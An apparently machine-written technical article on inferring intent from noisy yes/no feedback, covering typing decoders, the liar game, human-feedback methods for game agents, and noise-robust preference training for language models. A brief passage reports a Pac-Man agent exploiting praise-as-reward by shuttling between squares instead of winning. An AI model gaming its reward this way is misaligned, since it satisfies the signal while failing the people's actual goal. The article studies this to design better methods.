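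Bursts of errors did less damage than one might expect. The simulated button alternated between a good state, in which every press registered correctly, and a bad state, in which every press was reversed. As the bursts grew longer, more selections were wrong, but each selection took fewer presses, because presses that agree with one another raise the decoder's confidence faster. The two effects nearly cancelled out once Williamson and colleagues included the effort of undoing wrong selections. They estimated this effort with a formula that assumes independent errors, so the result may understate the damage from bursts long enough to disrupt the undo as well. They also suggest working on several letters of a word in random order, so that a burst slightly harms each letter instead of ruining one.

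A person may also change their mind halfway through a selection. Earlier presses that pointed away from the new target then count as errors. In one set of simulations with a 15% press error rate, the person switched at the halfway point to a target a quarter of the line away. The decoder's uncertainty rose as the new presses contradicted the old ones, then fell, and it selected the new target in 99.2% of trials. Late changes were harder to recover from than early ones, and a larger safety margin helped.

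Apart from the change of mind, the person in all these simulations knows where the target is and tries to press towards it. Williamson and colleagues exclude both lasting problems of thinking or perception and malicious or deliberate wrong answers from their claims.

Lasting mistakes must be excluded because the decoder cannot detect them. Suppose a person mistakes a neighbouring square for the one they need. They press towards the wrong square every time, so the decoder's uncertainty falls at the normal rate and it selects that square with full confidence. The number of presses is normal too, so the estimated error rate does not rise. Mistakes that depend on what a person is judging have the same effect.

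### Guarding against a limited number of lies

One branch of mathematics drops the assumption that errors are random. In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it with yes/no questions, knowing that some of the answers may be lies. The first player can lie whenever it does the most damage, but only a limited number of times.

Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be a lie. Without lies, 20 are enough. Asking every question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, would take up to 41. The right answer is 25, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different series of answers: one with no lie, and one for each question that the lie could fall on. No two numbers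 may share a series, and only 2^q series exist, so q has to satisfy

n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q

For a million numbers, the minimum is 25 questions. The questioner uses the first 20 to ask about the binary digits of the number. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. Five more questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, identify the correct number among these 21.

In a longer game, the liar may be allowed to lie in a fixed fraction of the answers. Elwyn Berlekamp proved in 1964 that the questioner can guarantee success if that fraction is below one third, but not if it is one third or more (Gupta and Zhang, 2024, *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*). To see why success isn't guaranteed at one third, suppose three targets remain. Any yes/no question puts at least two of them on the same side, and the liar can give the answer that fits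 the larger group, so each answer counts against at most one target. After n answers, the liar can arrange for two targets to have no more than about n/3 answers against them, and either could be the real one.

Below one third, this protection is surprisingly cheap. Deppe, Maringer and Lebedev (2020), in *How to apply the rubber method for channels with feedback*, give the formula for the best possible rate. Up to an error rate of about 19%, it is the same as for random errors. From there to one third, it is

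(1 − 3f) × log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69(1 − 3f) bits per answer

When 25% of answers are wrong, an ideal questioner needs about 5.8 answers per bit if a liar chooses the errors and 5.3 if the errors are random. When a third are wrong, the questioner needs 12 answers per bit if the errors are random, but no number of answers is enough against a liar.

Choosing each question after seeing the previous answer matters more here than it does with random errors. *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (Ruzomberka, Jang and colleagues, 2023) explains that this feedback cannot raise capacity when errors are random, but can when they are the worst possible. Without feedback, the limit on the share of wrong answers falls from one third to one quarter.

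These guarantees cover lies in any pattern, including systematic errors, but only while wrong answers stay below one third of the total. Someone who confuses two targets will answer wrongly whenever a question separates them. Few questions do at first, but once the decoder has eliminated the other targets, every useful question does. The share of wrong answers then rises past the limit.

### The conditions for decoding

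The Glasgow results depend on six conditions. Extra presses or an undo can often compensate for a change of mind, a burst of errors or a slightly wrong estimate of the error rate, but not for a person who doesn't know the right answer.

| Condition | How the experiment met it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The target stays fixed and belongs to a known set | The red square stayed in one of 4,096 positions | A change of target costs extra presses, and the decoder can never select a target outside the set |
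| The person knows the right answer to each question | The square was in plain view | The decoder selects what the person wrongly believes to be the target |
| Errors are roughly independent | The computer decided each reversal separately | Runs of errors produce more wrong selections |
| The decoder knows the error rate approximately | The decoder assumed slightly more errors than the computer introduced | Too low an estimate causes many wrong selections, and too high an estimate slows the person down |
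| The decoder chooses the questions | The software placed each dividing line | Some answers carry little information, or none if every remaining target calls for the same answer |
| A display shows the decoder's current belief | The screen zoomed in or out after each press | The person cannot adapt to earlier errors and would need a long error-correcting code |

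## Training a game-playing agent with "right" and "wrong"

A person watching a program play a game can judge its moves by pressing one button for "right" and another for "wrong". Each press is evidence about a move, just as a click in ColorCode is evidence about a letter. The goal is now to infer the best action in each position.

Game-playing programs usually learn by reinforcement learning. The program, or agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards from the game and gradually favours the actions that lead to the most reward. Learning can take many games because the agent starts out playing almost at random, so a person's comments can save time. Many earlier systems turned the comments into extra reward, such as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". But it is unclear how many points a "right" should be worth in a game where winning earns 500, and the agent may collect praise instead of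 winning. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) found that this approach could leave Pac-Man shuttling between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near. Their method, Advise, uses the comments only as evidence about which action is best.

### From labels to probabilities

Advise needs one number about the trainer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. C equals 1 − f, where f is the error rate.

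Suppose Pac-Man moves up from a particular square and the trainer labels the move. Before any labels, the agent treats "up is good" and "up is bad" as equally probable. As with the carer's question about the window, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C) for each "right" and divides them by the same factor for each "wrong". If D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for that move, the odds that it is good are

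(C / (1 − C))^D

Converting the odds to a probability gives

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.7 and D = 3, this is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93.

This formula judges each action separately, so several can be good at once. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each position. A "right" for up then also counts against the other moves, and each action's probability is proportional to (C/(1 − C))^D, where D is that action's own value. If Pac-Man can go up, left or down and only up has labels, with D = 3, the three weights are 12.7, 1 and 1. Up then has a probability of 86%, compared with 93% when each action is judged separately, because it started at one third instead of one half.

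The agent also learns from the game itself. Griffith and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning that keeps a range of plausible values for the long-term reward of each action. The agent repeatedly draws a random value from each action's range and counts how often each action has the highest value. These counts give a second set of probabilities. Advise multiplies them by the first set and rescales the results to add up to 1.

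| Source of the probabilities | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer's labels | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The game's rewards | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both combined | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The agent then picks its move at random according to the combined probabilities, so it goes up about three times in four and still tries the alternatives. If the trainer has said nothing about a position, the agent relies on its own experience. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two sources are independent once the best action is fixed. A trainer who says "right" whenever the score rises would break this condition, and the agent would count the same evidence twice.

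Griffith and colleagues also state the assumption that lets the noisy-button model apply to training. They assume that the person "knows the right answer" and that errors arise only between what the person means and what the agent receives. The Glasgow experiment met this condition by showing people a bright red square, but the best move in a game can be much harder to see.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

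Griffith and colleagues did not test this assumption, because their teacher was a program that looked up the best move in a hand-made list. It gave no label on a set share of moves and gave the wrong label at random with probability 1 − C. The games were small. Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. Where a position had several best moves, they added a small penalty to all but one to keep the assumption of a single best move true.

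Action Biasing was the strongest of three rival methods. It converts labels into points and adds them to the agent's estimate of each action's value when the agent chooses a move. The table shows how much each method gained over an agent without a teacher in 300 games, scaled by the maximum possible reward. Zero means the teacher made no difference.

| Moves labelled | C | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: Action Biasing | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: Action Biasing |
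|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

(The paper's own table swaps the settings for the second and last rows, but its text gives them correctly.)

The advantage of using probabilities is clearest in the last row. At C = 0.55, one label should multiply the odds by only 1.2, so Advise gives the teacher's labels almost no weight and does no harm. Action Biasing gave these nearly worthless labels as much weight as perfect ones, and made Pac-Man perform worse than with no teacher. Another method, which sometimes chose the action with the best feedback, did far worse still, at −2.87. The comparison favours Advise, though, because Advise received the true value of C in every case, while the other methods kept settings that Griffith and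 colleagues had tuned for a perfect teacher.

Action Biasing did best in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time. Griffith and colleagues think it gave the labels too much influence, but that this helped because the labels were frequent enough to push the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. Overconfidence in the labels also helped Advise, which learned faster in both games with C set to 1 when the true C was 0.8.

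That looks like the opposite of the Glasgow result, where assuming too few errors did more harm than assuming too many. The results probably differ because a typing decoder stops collecting answers once it is confident, whereas a game-playing agent returns to the same positions and gets more labels. If the agent follows a wrong label, the next few will probably correct it. But Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a bad strategy when labels are rare.

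They also tested the methods on a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 positions. Advise still helped without any adjustment, because its parameter C describes the teacher rather than the game. The three other methods had almost no effect, because their settings made the labels lose influence before the agent had learned the larger game.

### Estimating each trainer's reliability

With a real trainer, C is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to estimate each trainer's C during learning.

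The method compares a trainer's labels with what the agent currently believes. Let P be the probability that an action is the best one in its position. A "right" for that action is correct with probability P, and a "wrong" is correct with probability 1 − P. The new estimate of C is the expected share of correct labels:

C = (P × number of "right" + (1 − P) × number of "wrong") / total number of labels

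The calculation starts from C = 0.5, where labels have no effect, so the first value of P depends only on the game's rewards. Suppose those rewards make the agent 90% sure that up is best, but a trainer has labelled up "right" twice and "wrong" eight times. The first estimate of C is then (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8)/10 = 0.26. The method recalculates P with this value. Since the trainer now seems to be wrong most of the time, the eight "wrong" labels count in favour of up. P rises to nearly 1, and the next estimate of C is 0.20. The method averages such estimates over the positions the agent visits.

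As with swapped buttons, a trainer with C = 0.2 is as useful as one with C = 0.8 if the agent knows each trainer's C. If the trainer with C = 0.8 says "right" and the one with C = 0.2 says "wrong", each label multiplies the odds that the action is right by 4. Together they raise the probability that it is right from 50% to 94%.

The game's rewards give this method an independent check on the trainer's labels, whereas ColorCode could compare clicks only with its own selections. Without the rewards, a trainer who reverses every label would look like one with the opposite aim.

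Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on the small Pac-Man grid with eight simulated trainers, whose values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled about a fifth of the moves. The estimates of C converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without trainers or with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. With a single trainer who was usually wrong, fixing C at 0.8 severely damaged learning.

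Yamagata and colleagues point out that a low estimate can be the fault of a badly designed reward rather than the trainer. In that case, the people running the system should change the reward.

The estimate is also an average over positions, so it can hide systematic error. A trainer who misunderstands how the ghost moves might always be right in nine positions out of ten and always wrong in the tenth. Their C would be 0.9, so three "right" labels for a losing move in the tenth position would multiply its odds by 729. The agent's own losses may eventually outweigh those labels, but more labels from that trainer in that position would make the error worse. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of positions, which they had not yet tried. The agent would need enough experience of each group to judge the trainer's labels there.

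### Twenty-six human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) first tested Advise's approach with feedback from people. The 26 volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised giving feedback and then watched videos of games the experimenters had played. After each move, Pac-Man paused so that they could press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves. Agents then learned the game with the help of these labels, on the assumption that people were right 70% of the time.

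For comparison, Cederborg and colleagues built a simulated teacher from a strategy that always won. The teacher approved moves that matched the strategy, disapproved of those that didn't, and gave no feedback in positions the strategy had never encountered. The table gives each agent's average score over 1,000 games of learning. All the agents eventually mastered both boards, so a higher average means faster learning.

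| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels improved the score twice as much as the simulated teacher's on the first board and more than three times as much on the second, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do better. The simulated teacher used only one winning strategy and labeled moves from others "wrong", while people accepted moves from several. The agent could use labels that supported several strategies because the version of the formula in this experiment treated each action separately.

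The simulated teacher's mistakes were systematic because it followed its rule perfectly and would have labeled the same winning move "wrong" every time. The result therefore shows that people's labels were more useful than those of a teacher whose rule for good play was too narrow, but not that people make few errors. It also suggests that a test with a simulated teacher can mislead in either direction, depending on the knowledge built into the teacher.

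The calculation assumes that the labels are independent of each other, which Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is only an approximation. A person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Repeated labels would then raise the agent's confidence without giving it new information, as with the Philadelphia question. The experiment measured how quickly agents learned but not how often people repeated a mistake, so it doesn't show how much this matters.

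### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves on average. A two-button typing system can wait for the next press, but the game continues, so the agent has to interpret the missing label.

Cederborg and colleagues tried to settle this by telling volunteers how Pac-Man would interpret silence. After the first set of videos, half were told that it would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it could have done better. They then all judged the same games in mirror image, so that the games would look new. Telling people that silence would mean "good" made their labels much less useful, as the table shows. One likely reason is that they had to save "c" for moves they were sure were the best, which left the agent with less explicit praise.

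Using the labels from before these instructions, Cederborg and colleagues compared agents that interpreted silence differently. Agents learned faster when they treated silence as approval, even with labels from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". This benefit may have come from the quality of the moves in the videos, which were better than random play, instead of from what people meant by silence. An agent that treated every move in the videos as good, whatever people had said, also learned faster than one that treated every move as bad.

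Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, worked out how to interpret silence from different kinds of trainer. Some dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and do nothing after bad behaviour, so when they give no treat, it means a mild "wrong".

In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and errs with probability ε. The trainer then decides whether to respond. After an action that seems correct, the trainer withholds praise with probability μ⁺, and after one that seems incorrect, withholds blame with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is therefore

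(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action was incorrect

Suppose a trainer misjudges 10% of actions, praises 90% of those that seem correct and criticises only 10% of those that seem incorrect. The trainer then stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so silence divides the odds that an action was correct by about 4.6. A "right" multiplies those odds by 9. If the trainer withholds praise and criticism equally often, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent should ignore it.

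An agent that misjudges when the trainer tends to stay silent will make systematic errors, even if the trainer makes none. If it assumes that the trainer only criticises, but the trainer only praises, it will treat every silence after a mistake as approval. Loftin and colleagues therefore built a version of their method that infers μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. Where explicit labels have already made the correct action clear, the agent checks whether silence tends to follow correct or incorrect actions, and it uses this to interpret silence where the correct action is still uncertain.

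Trainers differed in how often they praised and criticised. In two studies with volunteers, many of them dog trainers, people mostly praised and seldom criticised in 125 of 227 training sessions. They usually did both in 93 sessions and mainly criticised in only six. Among paid online workers who trained the same animated dog, praise and criticism were both frequent in 85% of sessions, so no single interpretation of silence would have suited both groups.

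The task was to teach the dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of a field. In the earlier paper on this work, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), the agent that inferred the trainer's habits learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for an otherwise similar agent that ignored silence. Most trainers in that study came from dog-training forums and were likely to leave mistakes unpunished, so silence was unusually informative.

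These studies are also among the few to measure how often people give the wrong label. Explicit labels were wrong about 8.5% of the time among the volunteers and 3.4% among online workers. One person described hitting the wrong buttons, and another had trouble with the timing. Such slips, which the noisy-button model describes, were the main source of error in this task, where anyone could see which way the dog should run.

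### Praise for getting better

A trainer can also give the same action different labels without making a mistake. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, some workers saw it walk straight through the green squares, others saw it take an unnecessary detour around them, and the rest saw it take the best route. In the third round, all the workers saw it take the detour.

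People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Those whose dog had previously walked through the green squares gave the first step of the third round an average rating of 9.8. The same step averaged −18.3 among people whose dog had already been taking the detour and −10.8 among those whose dog had been taking the best route. People were judging the step against what the dog had done before.

This is a problem for Advise. Suppose a trainer says "right" five times while the detour is an improvement, then "wrong" three times because the dog should now take the best route. D is 2, so at C = 0.7 Advise gives the detour an 84% probability of being good. It treats the three recent labels as mistakes, although the trainer gave them deliberately.

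MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = expected reward after taking it − expected reward from current behaviour

Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, so it deserves praise, but an advantage of −4 for a dog that always takes the best route, so it then deserves criticism. The best route's advantage falls from 10 to nearly zero as the dog learns it, which would explain why trainers stop praising behaviour that has become routine.

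The experiment only partly supports this idea. For a dog that already takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but people rated it −18.3. They seem to have been judging the dog against the goal as well as against its past behaviour, or losing patience.

Their algorithm, COACH, makes an action somewhat more likely after positive feedback, somewhat less likely after negative feedback, and changes nothing after silence, so later criticism can undo earlier praise. It does not count labels or keep a probability for each possible target. In a demonstration, one of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER, an older method that learns to predict the trainer's ratings, succeeded only with the three simpler behaviours. In one case, the robot had learned from many rapid rewards to stay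 still near the ball. A single further reward for staying made it drive off, because TAMER responded to the smaller reward by lowering its estimate of what staying was worth. The demonstration had only one trainer, an expert, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour even when the feedback follows the advantage function. They proved that a modified version converges with this kind of feedback, with feedback that labels actions as right or wrong, and with rewards given by the trainer.

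Designers can try to get trainers to give feedback in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of changing the algorithm to suit the trainers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports studies in which people compared examples of an agent's behaviour. The researchers showed some people the quantities that the algorithm assumed they were using, trained others to follow its model of preferences, and reworded the question for a third group. Each approach brought people's answers significantly closer to at least one of the models tested. Asking "Was that the best move?" instead of "Was that good?" might also discourage trainers from praising moves that are merely improvements. Designers should test such instructions first, because a plausible instruction about silence made the Pac-Man volunteers' labels worse.

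### Answering to steer the system

Trainers who praise improvement are already thinking about what the agent will do next. Some people go further and choose their answers for the effect they expect. Someone who quite liked a film may give it a thumbs down because they don't want ten more like it recommended. A system that treats the answer as a noisy report of their opinion will wrongly infer that they disliked the film.

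Katt and Kaski (2026) model such people in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Their simulated user has a target, an idea of the system's current beliefs and a goal for what those beliefs should become. The closer an answer would bring the system to that goal, the more likely the user is to give it. The probability of an answer therefore depends on all the earlier questions and answers, so the system can no longer multiply by a fixed factor for each response.

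In one simulation, the system searched for a user's favourite option by asking for scores. It came closer to the favourite when the user chose scores strategically instead of giving true ones, provided that the user understood how the system worked. The results were worse when the user misunderstood the system. In another simulation, users chose which items to label as liked or disliked. When they took the seemingly sensible approach of labelling their favourite and items they only just disliked, the system learned much more slowly than it did from randomly chosen items. These early results, which involved no human participants, suggest that strategic answers can carry more information than honest ones if the user and the system have accurate models of each other, and less if they don't.

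Katt and Kaski's users want the system to succeed, but when developers combine answers from many people, some may want to skew the system towards their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of labellers who misreport their preferences so that a language model will favour narratives they agree with. According to the paper, existing methods typically assume honest answers.

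The incentive depends on how developers combine the answers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), learning from pooled comparisons can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. Suppose a labeller prefers answer X to Y and Y to Z, and expects Y to be X's main rival. Honest comparisons give X two wins, Y one and Z none. If the labeller falsely claims that Z is better than Y, X still has two wins but Y has none. Possible defences include using voting rules that are harder to manipulate and offering a third response.

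Estimating each person's reliability, as Yamagata and colleagues do, would be a weak defence. It exposes a trainer who is wrong most of the time, but this labeller answered two of the three comparisons honestly. Someone who judges hundreds of pairs and lies only about the few that matter to them would have a consistency close to 1, and the system would give their lies as much weight as their honest answers.

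## Language models that treat wrong answers as random flips

Developers of language models treat wrong answers as random flips, as Advise and the typing systems do. They make this assumption when a model asks a user yes/no questions to find out what the user wants, and when they train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers.

### Choosing the next question

ColorCode only has to divide a fixed set of keys, but a language model helping someone find a film has to write its own questions. The model can generate several, and software can then calculate which one is most worth asking.

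*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of Battleship. One player tries to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid and can ask up to 15 yes/no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. The software infers a hidden board rather than a user's wish, but it uses the same method as for typing. It keeps a large sample of boards that could be the real one. A language model proposes questions in English and translates each into a short program, which the software runs on every sampled board to find the correct answer for that board. When the partner answers, the software updates the probability of each board, as ColorCode does for each key.

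The best question is the one with the greatest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty about the target. If p is the probability that the correct answer is yes, then

expected information gain = h(f + (1 − 2f)p) − h(f)

As with ColorCode's clicks, this is the uncertainty about which answer will arrive minus the uncertainty due to errors alone. When every question has the same error rate, the best question is therefore always the one with the most even split between yes and no.

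For Llama-4-Scout, a small model, choosing among up to ten questions in this way cut the share of questions whose answers could not have told it anything from 18.5% to 0.2%. Better questions alone raised its shooting accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, by less than 0.03. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 when the software also used its probabilities to choose where to shoot and when to stop asking. The small model's main weakness was in using the answers, which software can do well with Bayes' rule. GPT-5 did not improve significantly when software chose its questions or shots, so the method may matter less for the stronger models available now.

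### Using the model's own probabilities

A program can work out the correct answer to a Battleship question for every possible board, but no program can do this for a question about someone's taste in films. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gets the probabilities from the language model instead. The model lists possible targets that fit the answers so far, and the software's prior treats them all as equally probable. For each target and each candidate question, the model then estimates how probable each answer would be if that were the target, and these estimates serve as the error model.

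The uncertainty of an answer can then differ from question to question. Suppose the model has listed four possible tastes in films. It estimates that a person with either of the first two would say yes to "Do you enjoy being frightened?" with probability 0.95, and a person with either of the others with probability 0.05. Beforehand, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a yes/no question. Knowing the person's taste would reduce this to 0.29 bits, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits. The answer to "Do you prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla?" is just as uncertain beforehand, but knowing the person's taste in films would not reduce that uncertainty, so the expected gain is zero. A method based only on how evenly the answers split would rate the two questions equally.

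Choudhury and colleagues tested this with the game 20 Questions, using six language models and 300 targets: 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37 percentage points over prompting the model to ask a good question. The largest gain was for Mistral-Large with celebrities, where success rose from 19% to 91%, compared with 63% when choosing the question that split the possible targets most evenly.

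They also tried the method on 200 written profiles of people's tastes in films. After five multiple-choice questions, the model recommended ten films, which a second language model rated against the profile. The recommendations scored higher than those from the simpler methods, most clearly when the questions and answers came from different kinds of model.

### When the user gives a wrong answer

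These probabilities describe how a language model expects people to answer, not how often a person slips. BED-LLM also removes a possible target if the model considers one of the user's answers too improbable for it. One slip on a clear-cut question could therefore eliminate the right target for good, whereas the carer's calculation would only divide that target's odds by nine. If one answer in ten is a slip, the chance that all 20 answers are correct is 12%. The experiments do not show how often slips would eliminate the right target, because a language model gave all the answers and nobody deliberately introduced errors.

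*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a less strict rule for a similar guessing game. It keeps every candidate but lowers the probability of those that conflict with an answer, because answers to open-ended questions can be noisy. The answerer can also say "pass", which lowers a candidate's probability less than a conflicting answer does.

An older study, *Learning to Ask* (Zou and Kanoulas, 2019), measured how much wrong answers harmed a shopping search that asked whether the user was interested in particular terms, such as a brand or a colour. Simulated shoppers answered according to whether the term appeared in the description or reviews of the product they wanted, and gave the wrong answer at a fixed rate. The table shows the results for 8,192 home and kitchen products, alongside the most information that 20 answers can carry at each error rate.

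| Wrong answers | Right product in the top five after 20 questions | Capacity of 20 answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 20 |
| 10% | 75% | 10.6 |
| 20% | 43% | 5.6 |
| 30% | 17% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1% | 0 |

Narrowing 8,192 equally likely products to five takes about 10.7 bits, so much of this decline is unavoidable with only 20 questions. At the higher error rates, the search did somewhat better than that limit suggests because it had learned from other purchases which products were likely in each category.

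Zou and Kanoulas also tried error rates that depended on the question. Their simulated shoppers made more mistakes on terms that were rare in the product category, answering wrongly up to half the time. When the search accounted for these error rates and avoided questions that shoppers were likely to get wrong, it ranked the right product in the top five after 20 questions in 40% of cases, compared with 31% when it didn't. This helps only if the designer knows which questions people get wrong, and Zou and Kanoulas chose their error formula without data from real shoppers.

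Whether a single error rate is good enough depends on who is answering. The 42 people who played Battleship answered 92.8% of simple questions correctly and 91.9% of those that depended on the earlier conversation, so one rate describes them well. GPT-4o answered 72.8% of the simple questions correctly but only 60.4% of the others.

### Correcting ratings for random flips

A model can also learn from ratings that users give its output. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the model's prediction fits the rating and large when it doesn't. In a simple version, the model predicts the probability p that an output is good. The loss is ln(1/p) if the user gave a thumbs-up and ln(1/(1 − p)) if they gave a thumbs-down.

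KTO trains language models directly on ratings. It makes approved outputs more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) points out that KTO needs only one yes/no label per output. Many other methods need a person to compare two outputs.

If users press the wrong thumb at a known rate f, developers can correct the loss:

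corrected loss = ((1 − f) × loss on the given label − f × loss on the opposite label) / (1 − 2f)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one. An error there means marking the worse answer, but the same algebra works for single ratings.

Suppose an output is good and the model gives it an 82% probability of being good. The loss is then about 0.2 for a thumbs-up and 1.7 for a thumbs-down. If 10% of answers are wrong (f = 0.1), the uncorrected loss averages 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.35. The correction changes the loss to (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.7)/0.8 = 0.0125 for a thumbs-up and (0.9 × 1.7 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.8 = 1.8875 for a thumbs-down. The average is then 0.9 × 0.0125 + 0.1 × 1.8875 = 0.2, the same as if nobody had made mistakes.

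The average stays right at any error rate below one half, but the individual losses move further and further apart.

| Error rate f | Corrected loss, thumbs-up | Corrected loss, thumbs-down | Average | Ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 0.2 | 1 (baseline) |
| 0.25 | −0.55 | 2.45 | 0.2 | 5 times as many |
| 0.4 | −2.8 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 43 times as many |
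| 0.49 | −36.6 | 38.5 | 0.2 | about 4,400 times as many |

At f = 0.5, the ratings carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out the formula, suggests that real error rates mostly lie between 5% and 20%, where the correction is still fairly stable.

The correction is right on average, but this is a limited guarantee because most outputs get only one rating. In ordinary training, a label's influence is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the labelled answer, so it shrinks as p rises. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction adds a constant f/(1 − 2f) to this influence. The constant is 0.125 at f = 0.1 but 2 at f = 0.4, so every label, right or wrong, keeps a strong influence even when p is close to 1. The noisy-button decoder avoids this problem by using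 the probability of the observed label, (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), instead of subtracting the loss for the opposite label.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the correction under the conditions it assumes. They flipped a share of 19,852 comparisons at random, gave the correction the true flip rate and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. An automated judge then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two did equally well. With 10% of labels flipped, the correction raised the win rate from 45.9% to 49.4%, recovering most of the loss. With 30% flipped, it raised the win rate from 34.5% to 40.0%, recovering only about a third of the loss.

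Luo and colleagues' own method did better, with win rates of 53% to 55% at all three flip rates they tested. It weights each comparison separately and lowers the weight when the partly trained model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. Its win rate was also above 50% with no added flips, perhaps because the original labels contained mistakes.

This method assumes that what the model learns first is roughly right. Luo and colleagues warn that errors tied to particular features of the answers can break that assumption. If raters consistently favour a bad kind of answer, the model may learn to favour it too, and the few labels that contradict it will then look like errors.

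### When errors depend on the output

Correcting every label with the same error rate can also make a consistent mistake worse. Suppose raters judge most answers correctly but approve every long, confident answer that is wrong, and these make up a tenth of all answers. The overall error rate is 10%. If a share q of the ratings for some kind of answer are thumbs-up, the corrected loss treats the true share as

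(q − f)/(1 − 2f)

With a flip rate of f = 0.1, a kind of answer with 90% approval gets a corrected share of 100%, which is right if the other 10% of ratings were slips. The long wrong answers have 100% approval, so their corrected share is an impossible 112.5%, when the true share is zero. Training pushes the model towards these answers harder than it would without the correction, and more ratings of the same kind will not help.

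Luo and colleagues found a similar failure in simulations where the chance of a flip depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The single-rate correction improved the overall estimate, mainly by bringing the estimated strength of the preferences closer to the truth. It did not improve their direction, meaning which features people preferred and in what proportion. The angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.591 without the correction and 0.592 with it, compared with 0.153 for a model that learned from the true labels. Luo and colleagues' own method reduced the angle only to 0.566.

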